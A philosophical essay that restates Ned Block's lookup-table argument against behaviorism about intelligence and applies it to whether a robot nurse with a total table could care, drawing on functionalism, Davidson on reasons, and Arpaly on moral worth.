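# Lookup-table machines and values: can a system act caringly without caring?

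## Block's lookup-table argument about intelligence

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each input with an output. A machine using one retrieves its answers instead of working them out, much as a traveler does with a phrasebook. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a lookup table big enough to hold a sensible reply to anything someone could type in an hour. A machine equipped with it would converse as well as a person does, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence. Later writers nicknamed the machine Blockhead, and the example is now the standard objection to the view that thinking is just a matter of behaving in the right ways. A similar question is whether a machine could do everything a caring agent does without caring about anything. Block's original argument was about conversation, and it began with the Turing test.

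### The Turing test

The test comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most later writers discuss, a judge exchanges typed messages with one person and one machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart.

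In Turing's test, the players type their answers, which hides their looks and voices, but the conversation can cover any topic. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The sum is 34957 plus 70764, and the player waits half a minute before answering 105621, which is a hundred too low. Machines are allowed to make human mistakes like this. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

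The programs of 2000 came nowhere near this, but language models have now passed the Turing test, at least under some conditions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit and followed Turing's own instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. Cameron Jones and colleagues then published experiments in which, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, judges took suitably prompted models for human as often as they did actual humans. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish, again without a time limit, though they had expected it to fail because models have far less Finnish than English text to learn from. Of 36 judges, 17 picked out the human, 16 picked the model, and 3 were too unsure to count either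 way. Block's 1981 question of what a pass would prove now applies to actual passes.

### From a test to a capacity

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block first revises the idea behind the Turing test so that his objection applies to its strongest version.

The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. This makes the test infallible by definition, as if temperature were whatever one particular thermometer reads. It rules out an intelligent machine failing because of a loose cable, or a stupid one passing by luck. The natural repair draws on behaviorism, the view that to have a mind is to behave, and to tend to behave, in certain ways. It defines intelligence as the disposition to pass, so any single result is only evidence of intelligence. A disposition is what a system would do in each situation it might meet, including those it never meets, just as a glass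 is brittle even if nobody ever drops it.

The test's result still depends on the judge. A sharp judge may spot a machine by a mechanical turn of phrase even if the machine is perfectly intelligent, and a gullible one may fall for a trick. Block's example of a trick is ELIZA, the program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It worked mainly by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The Finnish experiment is a more recent example of how the result depends on what judges look for. Segersven and Henttonen scored each method of judging on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for chance. Judges who relied on language, above all colloquial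 Finnish, scored −0.35, while those who relied on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models scored 0.29.

Block therefore drops the judge and speaks only of "sensible" replies. He doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without presupposing the notion of intelligence, but grants the behaviorist, for the sake of argument, that someone can.

The last repair replaces dispositions with capacities, and it answers the objections that had already defeated behaviorism about pain and desire. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that what a desire leads someone to do depends on that person's other mental states. A man who wants an ice cream cone will reach for one only if he thinks it is ice cream and not, say, axle grease. Hilary Putnam had imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain and never show it. A paralyzed person can also be in pain without being disposed to do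 anything. A definition of intelligence as a disposition faces similar problems, because an intelligent person may be unable to type or may prefer to act foolishly.

The difference between the two notions is easiest to see in the way Block writes them down. A disposition amounts to a list of conditionals about inputs and outputs:

- if input i₁ arrives, output o₁ follows;
- if input i₂ arrives, output o₂ follows; and so on.

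A capacity adds a condition on the inside:

- if the system is in state s₁ and input i₁ arrives, output o₁ follows;
- if the system is in state s₂ and input i₂ arrives, output o₂ follows; and so on.

The states might be working fingers or a willingness to cooperate. A paralyzed person has no disposition to answer a typed question but keeps the capacity, because they would answer if their fingers worked. The same is true of a clever person playing the fool, who would answer sensibly if willing to cooperate. Any mention of inner states is a concession for a behaviorist, although the states can be described in physiological rather than mental terms. Block allows the concession because he aims to show that it does not save behaviorism.

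Block calls the resulting view the neo-Turing Test conception. It holds that intelligence, at least as far as conversation goes, is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must therefore be able to respond sensibly to anything the interrogator could have typed, not only to what the interrogator actually types.

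This conception is harder to refute than it looks. Somebody can fake pain without feeling any, but faking intelligence perfectly, in reply to any question at all, would seem to take intelligence. Block tries to describe a machine that could do it without any.

### Building the machine

Block's construction starts by calling a string of sentences typable if a human typist could type them one after another in an hour or less. Only finitely many letter strings can be typed in an hour, so the set of typable strings is finite, though enormous.

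Block calls one of these strings sensible if it reads as a conversation in which at least one party talks sense. If the parties alternate sentences, a string qualifies when every even-numbered sentence is a reasonable contribution. If the first sentence is a challenge to talk nonsense, then nonsense is a sensible second sentence. The sensible strings are part of a finite set, so a large and clever team with enough time and money could in principle write them all down. To make the conversation convincing, the team would probably need a specific character with a specific past. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whom a nephew has brought to a teletype to answer silly questions.

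The machine is very simple. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine searches the list for the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

In a toy version, a conversation lasts two turns and the interrogator can make only three remarks: "Do you keep a pet?", "What did I just ask?" and "I don't believe you." Writers playing Aunt Bertha might store the following.

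| Opening remark | Stored first reply | Reply if "Do you keep a pet?" comes next | Reply if "What did I just ask?" comes next | Reply if "I don't believe you." comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you keep a pet?" | "A cat, Walter." | "Still just the cat." | "Whether I keep a pet." | "Come and meet him, then." |
| "What did I just ask?" | "Nothing yet, dear." | "A cat, Walter." | "What you had just asked." | "Suit yourself." |
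| "I don't believe you." | "I haven't said anything." | "A cat, Walter, and he's real." | "You didn't ask, you grumbled." | "So you said." |

Three openings with three follow-ups each make nine possible conversations, so the list holds nine strings of four sentences. If the interrogator opens with the question about pets, the machine compares that sentence with the start of each string, keeps the three that match, and types their second sentence, "A cat, Walter." The interrogator then types, "What did I just ask?" Only one string begins with those three sentences, and the machine types its fourth, "Whether I keep a pet."

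The machine matched letters, though anyone reading the transcript would say that Aunt Bertha remembered the question. It answers the same remark differently in each row because the writers stored a reply for every history of the conversation, not for every remark. The cat Walter appears in three cells because somebody wrote him in three times. If they had called him Rex in the bottom row, the machine would not have detected the inconsistency, because no part of it keeps track of a cat.

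Block also describes a more compact model, which searches a tree instead of a list of strings. The toy list stores 36 sentences and repeats the opening question about pets at the start of three strings. In the tree, each opening appears once, with its reply below it and the possible next remarks branching from there. The toy tree gives the same answers with only 24 sentences.

The full machine can be called a total table, meaning a lookup table with an entry for every possible history of inputs up to some length, in this case an hour of typed conversation.

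Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described this possibility before Block. In 1956 they remarked that a machine could in principle look up its response to every situation, including its past history, in a "dictionary", and that it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense. Jack Copeland's 2004 introduction to Turing's paper reprints the passage.

### The intelligence of a toaster

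If the programmers have done their work, the machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, so it is intelligent by the neo-Turing Test conception. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

The machine answers questions by itself, so the conception can't be saved by denying that the capacity is really the machine's. A defender might compare the machine to a two-way radio with a clever person at the other end, which also emits sensible replies but gets no credit for a capacity to make them. But the person behind the radio has to hear the question, whereas the people who wrote the machine's strings finished their work before the first question came and never receive any signal from the interrogator.

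The reasoning then runs as follows.

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence.
4. An intelligent person may have the same capacity, so the difference between the two must lie in how they produce their replies.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on "the character of the internal information processing that produces it". (Philosophers of logic use the same word for an unrelated view.) The full thesis is that two systems could be alike in everything they do, would do and could do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

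Block admits that the machine described so far doesn't quite show this, because it talks sensibly but not exactly as some actual person would. He fixes this by having the programmers derive each reply from a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha. The table and the aunt would then give the same answers to the same questions for an hour, though only the aunt would be thinking.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. A critic may suspect that Block has merely redefined "intelligent" by adding a condition about internal processing. Block replies with the story of Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, with Black in one game and White in the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move into the second game, carries the second grandmaster's answer back to the first, and so on to the end. People who learn of the method stop thinking he is a genius,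 but they do not feel that they have changed the meaning of "genius". The ordinary concept already allows that a performance can mislead. Block thinks his own machine's processing lacks a certain "richness", though he admits he can say little about it. Psychologism rules out only some ways of producing the behavior, and he accepts that Martians whose inner workings are quite different from ours could be as intelligent as anyone.

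Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe step 2 as the consensus among philosophers, though it is not unanimous. The table does process information, if clumsily, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* leaves open whether this, together with the right behavior, might give it some degree of intelligence. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, accepts step 2 but attacks step 4, arguing that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. For this to work, that behavior must differ from a person's in some relevant way. But Block designed the machine so that its replies show no difference during an hour of typed questions and answers, so the behaviorist has to look for one beyond the hour or outside the replies.

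### Why an imaginary machine is enough

Nobody could build the machine, because by Block's rough estimate an hour-long conversation would require more strings than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, meaning that its description contains no contradiction.

Block's machine doesn't have to exist to refute the neo-Turing Test conception, because that conception is an account of what intelligence is, and such an account has to cover all possible cases. Copeland gives a parallel. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, then every unmarried man of marriageable age is a bachelor, in the actual world and in any other that one can coherently describe. A single possible exception refutes an account of this kind, even if the exception never exists. The critic doesn't need a rival account either. Block writes that if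 someone's definition of life turned out to include paper clips, one could reject it on that ground without having a theory of life to offer.

Block also doubts that the conception can be defended as something more modest, such as an empirical hypothesis. He asks what evidence could support it, and finds no proponent who has shown that it would help an empirical theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this leaves a defender with perhaps only two options, which are to deny that the machine is even logically possible or to accept that it would be intelligent.

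Block's argument may not count against Turing himself. Copeland points out that Turing offered the game as a "criterion" of thinking, and said in 1952 that he was not trying to define it. A criterion has to work only in the actual world, where no such table exists. This seems right as a defense of Turing, and it leaves Block's argument intact. The machine shows that sensible conversation does not amount to intelligence, but whether such conversation is good evidence of intelligence depends on what kinds of machine can actually exist.

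The time limit looks like a weaker point in the argument, because the programmers have to know how long the test will last. Perhaps a fair test would have an unpredictable length. Block replies that people have limits too. Few could keep up a Turing test for ninety years and nobody could for five hundred, so a definition of intelligence that required endless conversation would exclude humans. A suitable table is logically possible for any length of test that a human could manage.

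Linguists such as Noam Chomsky hold that people can in principle understand sentences of any length, and that only death, boredom and finite memory prevent them. An objector can therefore argue that a person without these limits could talk forever, while the table would still run out. Block concedes that this is probably so. But describing such a person requires talking about language-processing mechanisms that could be given more memory, and motives that keep them running. That is a theory of what goes on inside, which behaviorists hoped to do without. Still, the concession means that Block's machine and a person are behaviorally equivalent, giving the same outputs to the same inputs, only in conversations up to some stated length.

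### From typed talk to a whole body

A critic might accept all this but object that talking is only a small part of what intelligent beings do. Block replies that he restricts the machine to typing for convenience. The construction needs only a finite number of possible inputs in a finite time, and he argues that sight, hearing and touch can also meet that condition.

One argument is empirical. If a film over all of a person's sense organs rounded off every signal finely enough, so that a value of 0.111… reached the nerves as 0.11, for example, it should make no difference to the brain or to behavior. Block thinks that sensory physiology supports this, but he relies instead on the conceptual argument that nothing in the idea of an intelligent being rules out coarse-grained senses. He imagines a creature that resembles humans in its actions and even in its thought processes, but whose eyes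 deliver a series of dot pictures, like those in a newspaper, with every dot either black or white. No one would call the creature stupid because of its eyes, yet it could see only a finite number of things in a given time. With a grid of 100 dots there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, and at ten pictures a second there are 2 to the power of 3.6 million possible hours of vision. That number is enormous but finite, so a list of them all is possible in principle.

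The same holds for movements. Programmers could then, in principle, pair every sequence of sensory inputs with a fitting action, just as they paired remarks with replies, and install the list in a robot. Block argues that an unintelligent robot could thus have every behavioral capacity that a person has. Philosophers who speak of Blockhead often mean this fuller version, a creature that looks human and has a stored response for every input it could tell apart at each stage of its life. It could sit up with a sick neighbor or pull a child out of a pond by taking each movement from the list.

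## The argument restated for caring

Caring about a person means valuing their welfare for its own sake. A nurse who looks after a patient purely for the wages may do the job perfectly without caring in this sense. Block's construction suggests that a system could behave perfectly without any motive at all.

Suppose Nora has given up her job to look after her brother Tom, who has had a stroke. A team of programmers wants to build a robot that looks like Nora and treats Tom exactly as she would. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson describe how to copy a whole lifetime of behavior, using a man they call Jones. For each moment of Jones's life, their "game of life" tree lists every combination of light, pressure and other influences that could reach the surface of his body, along with the response he would make to each. The tree covers 150 years in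 case he lives that long.

The robot nurse needs a tree covering only ten years, starting on the day Nora moves in with Tom. Because the entries cover whole histories, the robot can seem to remember and understand. When Tom pushes away his soup, it clears the bowl if he ate a big lunch, phones the doctor if he has refused food since the day before, and apologizes if it and Tom have just quarreled. The programmers wrote each response separately by working out what Nora would have done. Over those ten years, the robot and Nora are behaviorally equivalent, since they would respond in the same way to anything that could happen.

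### The argument and its critics

The argument then runs parallel to Block's.

1. The robot does, and in any situation would do, everything that a devoted carer would do.
2. The robot cares about nothing.
3. So caring is not a matter of behavior alone.

This conclusion is weaker than psychologism because it leaves open what else caring requires. The further requirement might be a certain kind of internal processing, but it might also be feeling or a shared childhood with Tom. A devoted carer cares by definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

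One objection to Premise 1 is that the robot doesn't really do what Nora does. She comforts Tom, while the robot only moves its arms and makes soothing sounds. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block quotes David Armstrong's distinction between "physical behaviour", which is the bare action of a body, and "behaviour proper", which implies a relationship to a mind. Comforting someone is behavior proper. But Armstrong's point was that it would be circular to explain what a mind is in terms of behavior that already presupposes one. The behaviorist therefore has to mean physical behavior, and the robot's physical behavior matches Nora's.

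Most of the disagreement concerns premise 2. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. The robot has all of Nora's dispositions to act, because its makers copied them. Whether it cares therefore depends on whether caring requires anything more and, if so, whether the robot has it.

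Behaviorists think that caring takes nothing more, so they reject premise 2. As Block describes their view, wanting something is just fitting the right set of conditionals, each pairing an input with the output that would follow. Every such conditional that is true of Nora is also true of the robot, so if she wants Tom to recover, the robot does too. Input-output functionalists have to agree. Unlike behaviorists, they hold that mental states are inner causes of behavior, but they also hold that only the behavior a state would produce makes it the state it is. Interpretationists have a similar reason to reject the premise. They think that to have desires is to be a system whose behavior is best explained and predicted by attributing desires to it, and the easiest way to predict the robot is to assume that it is devoted to Tom.

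Most functionalists accept premise 2. They define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, and a robot could match Nora's behavior without having any states that interact as hers do. We can adapt Block's example of a Coke machine to show how. A Coke costs a dime, and the machine has two states, S₁ and S₂. In S₁, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel produces no Coke and moves the machine into S₂. In S₂, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S₁. On a deliberately crude version of functionalism, S₁ is the desire for a dime and S₂ the desire for a nickel, though no functionalist believes that a Coke machine wants anything.

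A lookup table could replace this machine by listing the output after every sequence of coins up to some length. Two nickels would give nothing and then a Coke, and two dimes would give a Coke each time. Customers would notice no difference. But the original machine returns to S₁ after every sale, whereas the table has a separate entry for each point in each sequence, and no entry does the job of S₁.

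Philosophers who think that caring requires feeling will also accept premise 2 if they think the robot feels nothing. Some dispositionalists, who hold that a mental state is a set of dispositions, can accept it too. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), dispositionalists can answer the standard objections to purely behavioral accounts if they count dispositions to think or feel certain things as well as dispositions to act. Premise 1 covers only outward behavior, so the robot need not share Nora's disposition to worry when Tom is late home.

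One can also defend relying on behavior without rejecting either premise. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher argues that if a robot appears to care for someone, that person ought, other things being equal, to respond as if it does. He calls this "ethical behaviourism" and presents it as a thesis about evidence, which leaves open what mental states are. His main reason is that nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings, so behavior is the best evidence available. He doubts that facts about the brain should override it, and points to people with hydrocephalus who lack much of the usual brain tissue and still behave much like anyone else. The robot nurse is a harder case for him, because an engineer who opened its head would find not only that it had no brain but also the list, with every kind word already written down. Danaher's argument doesn't settle how much this discovery should count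 against ten years of kind behavior.

### Pretenders and machines without motives

Block needed an elaborate machine because he thought nobody could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent. Caring is easier to fake, because faking it takes intelligence but not caring. Block accepts that the older objections decisively refute behaviorism about pain, belief and desire, and caring about someone is largely a matter of what one wants for them. One of these objections is that different combinations of mental states can produce the same behavior. A person may display pain because they are in pain and have ordinary preferences, or because they are not in pain but have an overwhelming desire to appear to be. Similarly, devoted nursing may come from concern for Tom or from an overwhelming desire to seem concerned.

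An ordinary pretender doesn't quite refute behaviorism about caring. Suppose Tom's cousin Victor moves in and behaves just like Nora because he hopes to inherit the house. If Tom left the house to charity, Victor would leave and Nora would stay, so a behaviorist can reply that the two never had the same dispositions. To be a counterexample, Victor has to be a perfect pretender, whose preferences give "infinite weight", in Block's phrase, to seeming to care. He would also need some reason to carry on when he was sure that nobody would ever find out, such as a wish never to stop pretending. Such a person would be very odd, but he seems possible, and if he is, he refutes behaviorism about caring without the need for a lookup table.

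The table adds a case of not caring that involves no pretense. Block remarks in a footnote that his machine is not a perfect actor of this kind, "since it has no mental states". Victor doesn't care about Tom because he wants something else. If premise 2 is true, the robot doesn't care about Tom because it has no wants, so it doesn't want to get the house, deceive Tom or even follow its list.

The difference matters most for interpretationists. They can easily deny that the ordinary Victor cares, because assuming he wants the house predicts what he would do if the will changed, and assuming he is devoted does not. They have no rival assumption that predicts the robot's behavior better than the assumption that it cares, so they need some other reason to deny that it does.

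A pretender's behavior is also less secure than the robot's. Victor might tire of the house or grow to hate Tom, and he would then act differently in situations where he had always been kind. The robot has no motive that could change, so its responses would change only if it developed a fault or somebody edited the list.

Danaher draws a related distinction between kinds of deception by robots. In superficial state deception, a robot gives signs of a capacity or inner state that it lacks, for example by seeming to look at someone while seeing nothing. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Victor does both, since he displays a concern he lacks and conceals his greed, whereas the robot nurse has no greed to conceal. Danaher thinks hidden state deception can amount to betrayal. He usually doesn't count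 the superficial kind as deception, because on his view consistent signs of a state are the best reason to believe in it.

A system without motives can still serve someone else's motives. Danaher therefore recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with a man whose letters another man has written. If the programmers wanted Tom's house, they could write entries in which the robot, after nine years of patient nursing, hands him a deed to sign. But Nora would never do that, so premise 1 would be false. As long as premise 1 holds, the programmers' motives make no difference to how the robot treats Tom.

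### Partial and total tables

Premise 1 also requires the list to be complete. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes this a ground rule for discussing such machines, arguing that the table must be exhaustive, or total, and must not depend on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". A partial table covers only some situations, such as those its makers thought of or tested. Anyone who observes a system only in the covered situations cannot tell which kind of table it has.

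A partial table can still be convincing. Block notes that people in a long Turing test get bored, misread sentences and ramble. He suggests that a machine that had to do only as well as most people could combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Its replies to anything outside the stored conversations would depend on how good the tricks were.

Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, which searches through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best result it can guarantee against a perfect opponent. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every state of the board. If the table's entries are right, the two programs play identically. If someone then reverses the winning rule, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly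 because its search takes the rules into account. The table has no entries for the new rule, so it keeps producing the old moves and will lose to "any opponent with half a brain".

A single position shows the difference. X has the top left and top middle squares, O has the middle left and center squares, and it is X's turn. Under the usual rule, both programs play top right, complete the row and win. If the rule is reversed, that move loses at once. A minimax player can choose bottom left, which guarantees at least a draw, but the table's only entry for this board is still "top right".

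Shah concludes that when people describe an agent as pursuing a goal, they mean to predict what it will do in new circumstances. The minimax player, unlike the table, looks as if it is trying to win. But the table lost because its makers indexed it only by the state of the board, when they could have included the rule in force as well.

| Rule in force | Minimax player | Table indexed by board | Table indexed by board and rule |
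|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row wins | Top right, and wins | Top right, and wins | Top right, and wins |
| Three in a row loses | Bottom left, and is safe | Top right, and loses | Bottom left, and is safe |

The larger table is easy to make. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, boards, and two rules require at most 39,366 entries. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson similarly observe that changing one rule of chess can make a stored tree of moves useless, but that the tree could include branches for possible rule changes, which would make it even bigger without adding "any new point of principle". A total table in Block's sense already has these branches. A player learns of a new rule through some input, such as an announcement, and a total table has an entry for every history of inputs, including those that contain announcements.

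If its programmers had fixed the usual rule in its code, the minimax player would still have searched ahead, but it would have completed the row and lost just as the table did. So the table failed because it lacked the entries it needed, not because it was a table. The minimax player and the larger table can no longer be told apart by their play, but they still differ, because the minimax player works out its moves under the new rule, while somebody had to work out the table's moves in advance.

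Shah suggests calling an agent goal-directed if one can predict its behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. He excludes artificial goals such as "follow this particular policy", but human well-being counts, and anyone could predict the robot nurse's behavior by asking what would be best for Tom. A total table can therefore meet his condition. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and on that view this result is unsurprising.

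A robot nurse with a partial table could fail as Shah's table does. Suppose Tom has had grapefruit juice every morning for years, and his doctor then prescribes a heart medicine that is dangerous to take with it. Nora would stop buying grapefruit. If the programmers had written no entries for the prescription, and the robot fell back on the nearest entry it had, it would keep pouring the juice as gently as before. A robot with a total table would stop when Nora would.

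Even a drug invented after the programmers finished their work would cause the robot nurse no trouble. Block considers a similar objection to his conversation machine, that it could not discuss the latest news. He replies that the programmers could make it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for years. The nurse doesn't need this reply, because it can see newspapers and medicine leaflets, and its list covers anything that anyone could print on them.

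A total table specifies everything the robot would do during the ten years. Two philosophers could read it, agree on every response, and still disagree about whether the robot cares, because they disagree about what caring is. Further tests of its behavior could not settle their dispute.

A partial table raises the question of what the system will do in situations its entries don't cover. This question is urgent for anyone deciding whether to leave Tom alone with the robot. People who disagree about premise 2 can agree that it matters, and that good behavior in the covered situations may not answer it. Danaher's ethical behaviourism is compatible with this, since he requires signs that are both complete and consistent, and says that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see. Joe Carlsmith takes a similar approach to AI systems in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need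 to be?* He argues that their motivations need not be especially human-like, as long as they produce safe behavior on any dangerous inputs the systems actually receive, meaning inputs that give them an opportunity to go rogue.

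## The view that a table cares about nothing

People who think that the robot nurse cares about nothing need to explain what it lacks. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue the same about everyone who finds Blockhead, a lookup-table machine, mindless. They reject the easy explanation that everything the machine will ever do is fixed in advance. If determinism is true, everything a person will ever do is also fixed in advance, and a few random fluctuations would not make that person any more rational.

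A single entry from the robot's list makes a good test case. One night, thunder wakes Tom's six-year-old granddaughter Elsie, who is staying with him, and she appears in the doorway in tears. The robot finds the entry for everything it has sensed so far and does exactly what Nora would have done: it kneels, takes Elsie's hand and says, "It's only thunder. I'll sit with you until it stops."

### One desire, many actions

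Functionalists define a desire partly by its relations to other mental states. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis describes our ordinary understanding of the mind as a theory, folk psychology. People have built it up over thousands of years of watching one another, and they use it without being able to state it. In this theory, each mental state has a typical causal role, and states cause behavior "singly or in combination". Because the roles are described in terms of one another, Lewis defines the states together. If L, M and N were the only mental states, M would be the second member of a trio that jointly fills the combined role.

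So nothing is a desire in isolation. Nora's wish for Elsie to feel safe leads to different actions depending on what else she believes.

| What Nora believes | What her wish leads her to do | What the robot relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder has frightened Elsie | Sits with her until it stops | The entry for that history |
| Elsie can smell smoke | Checks the kitchen and reports back | A different entry |
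| Elsie is ashamed of crying | Says she can't sleep either and would like company | Another entry again |

One state in Nora contributes to what she does in all three situations, so if an illness destroyed it, she would act differently in each. Rewriting the robot's entry for the thunder would leave its other two entries unchanged.

Beliefs work the same way. Suppose Elsie mentions at supper that she hates having her hand held. Nora forms one belief, and it affects what she does during that night's storm, on the way to the bus and at the dentist's. The robot won't take Elsie's hand in any of these situations either, but only because the programmers left hand-holding out of every entry that follows such a remark.

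Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson trace the fault to how the table's earlier stages relate to its later ones. At any moment one node of the tree is active, meaning the machine will look there for the next input and produce the response stored beside it. Past events determine which node is active but not what it contains, because the programmers filled it in before the robot's first day. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe gets the cook to make the sauce but does not affect its ingredients.

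Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that thoughts depend on earlier thoughts. Someone who believes that Elsie cries only when she is frightened, and then hears her crying, tends to conclude that she is frightened, and this tendency is part of what makes the belief the belief it is. If a brain scientist used a probe to make someone think of a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about prime numbers, the proof would not show that person's intelligence, because their own earlier thoughts had not led to it. The argument is about thinking, but it extends to caring, since anyone who wants a child to feel safe must have beliefs about the child. If they are right, the lookup-table robot has no wish for Elsie's safety, and Blockhead refutes only input-output functionalism.

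The robot's defenders can answer that the active node is an inner state that depends on everything that has happened so far. They could collect all the nodes at which the robot would comfort Elsie if she were frightened, and define "wanting Elsie to feel safe" as being at any one of them. This definition is allowed, but Lewis points out that properties can be gerrymandered, like the property of being a club or a tub or a pub. The nodes have more in common than clubs and tubs, since they hold similar responses. But each node would produce its response whatever the others contained, so belonging to the collection does not help cause the response. Behaviorists required only similar responses, but functionalists also require a mental state to help cause them.

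For Lewis, a state that fills a role imperfectly may still deserve the name. If nothing comes close to filling the role, the name refers to nothing, and the boundary between these cases is vague. A total table is far from the boundary, because its entries never combine with one another. A system that relied partly on stored responses and partly on a few general states might be close to it, and there might then be no definite answer about whether it cared.

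### Acting for a reason

People can have a desire and still not act on it. Nora might want to comfort Elsie and also want to get away from Tom's snoring. That gives her two reasons to sit with Elsie, but perhaps only the snoring got her out of her chair. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the difference between having a reason and acting for it is causal. According to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004), his view is that a reason consists of a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. An agent acts for that reason only if the attitude and the belief cause the action. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for making the causal view dominant.

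Causation by a desire and a belief is not quite enough to make an action intentional, as one of Davidson's own examples shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused this, but he did not do it intentionally. So the attitude and belief must cause the action "in the right way", a condition that has proved hard to specify.

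This difficulty doesn't show that the robot acts for a reason. Davidson's conditions are necessary, so an agent that fails any of them is not acting for a reason. A match between the robot's sensory record and a stored string causes it to kneel, and neither the record nor the string is a favorable attitude toward comforting people or a belief about Elsie. The programmers may have written the entry because they thought it would comfort her, but that would be their reason for writing it, not the robot's reason for kneeling.

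Davidson's account needs something like the functionalist argument to establish that the robot has no attitudes or beliefs. Its own contribution is clearer if we suppose that engineers gave the robot a real wish for Elsie's happiness but left the list in control of its body. The robot would then care about Elsie, but it would not kneel out of care, because the wish would play no part in the kneeling.

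Some philosophers also require that the reason be of the right kind. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly discusses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The grocer does the right thing but earns no moral praise, since in a sense he does it by accident. Arpaly holds that he would deserve no credit even in a world where an invisible hand made the profit motive lead to right actions every time. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. On her view, people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar condition for moral worth.

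The invisible hand is relevant to a total table because the robot's defenders can point out that the robot will never let Elsie down. But if Arpaly is right, a perfect record doesn't make up for lacking the right reasons.

Arpaly's condition is not intellectually demanding. Sitting with Elsie is presumably right because she is frightened and will feel safer, and Nora can respond to that without thinking about morality. Arpaly's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that he ought to turn him in. On her reading, Huckleberry deserves praise because he has come to see Jim as a person and acts on that, though he never draws the moral conclusion. She contrasts this with a version in which some primitive mechanism moves Huckleberry, like the one that makes people favor animals with big eyes. This second Huckleberry would deserve no praise, because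 "he would not be acting for reasons at all". The robot is closer to him than to Kant's grocer, who does act for a reason, though a bad one.

It is hard to see how the robot could be responding to Elsie's fear, even if an objector points out that it would have used a different entry had she come in laughing. Nothing in the robot groups frightened faces together, because it finds its entry by matching the whole history exactly. Two tearful faces that differ by one dot in the camera image are different inputs, and the matching procedure separates them just as it separates a face from a teapot. They lead to the same comforting words only because the programmers wrote the same words twice.

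Arpaly treats concern for something as a form of desire and names three fairly reliable signs of it. People who are concerned about others tend to feel distress at the thought of wronging them, to notice trouble that others miss, and to keep going when helping is hard. The robot outwardly shows all three signs. But Arpaly notes that signs can mislead, and describes Steve, a teacher who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. His record is evidence that he is devoted to his students, but it would count for much less if it came from a blind work ethic that would have made him just as dependable as a manager of child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory.

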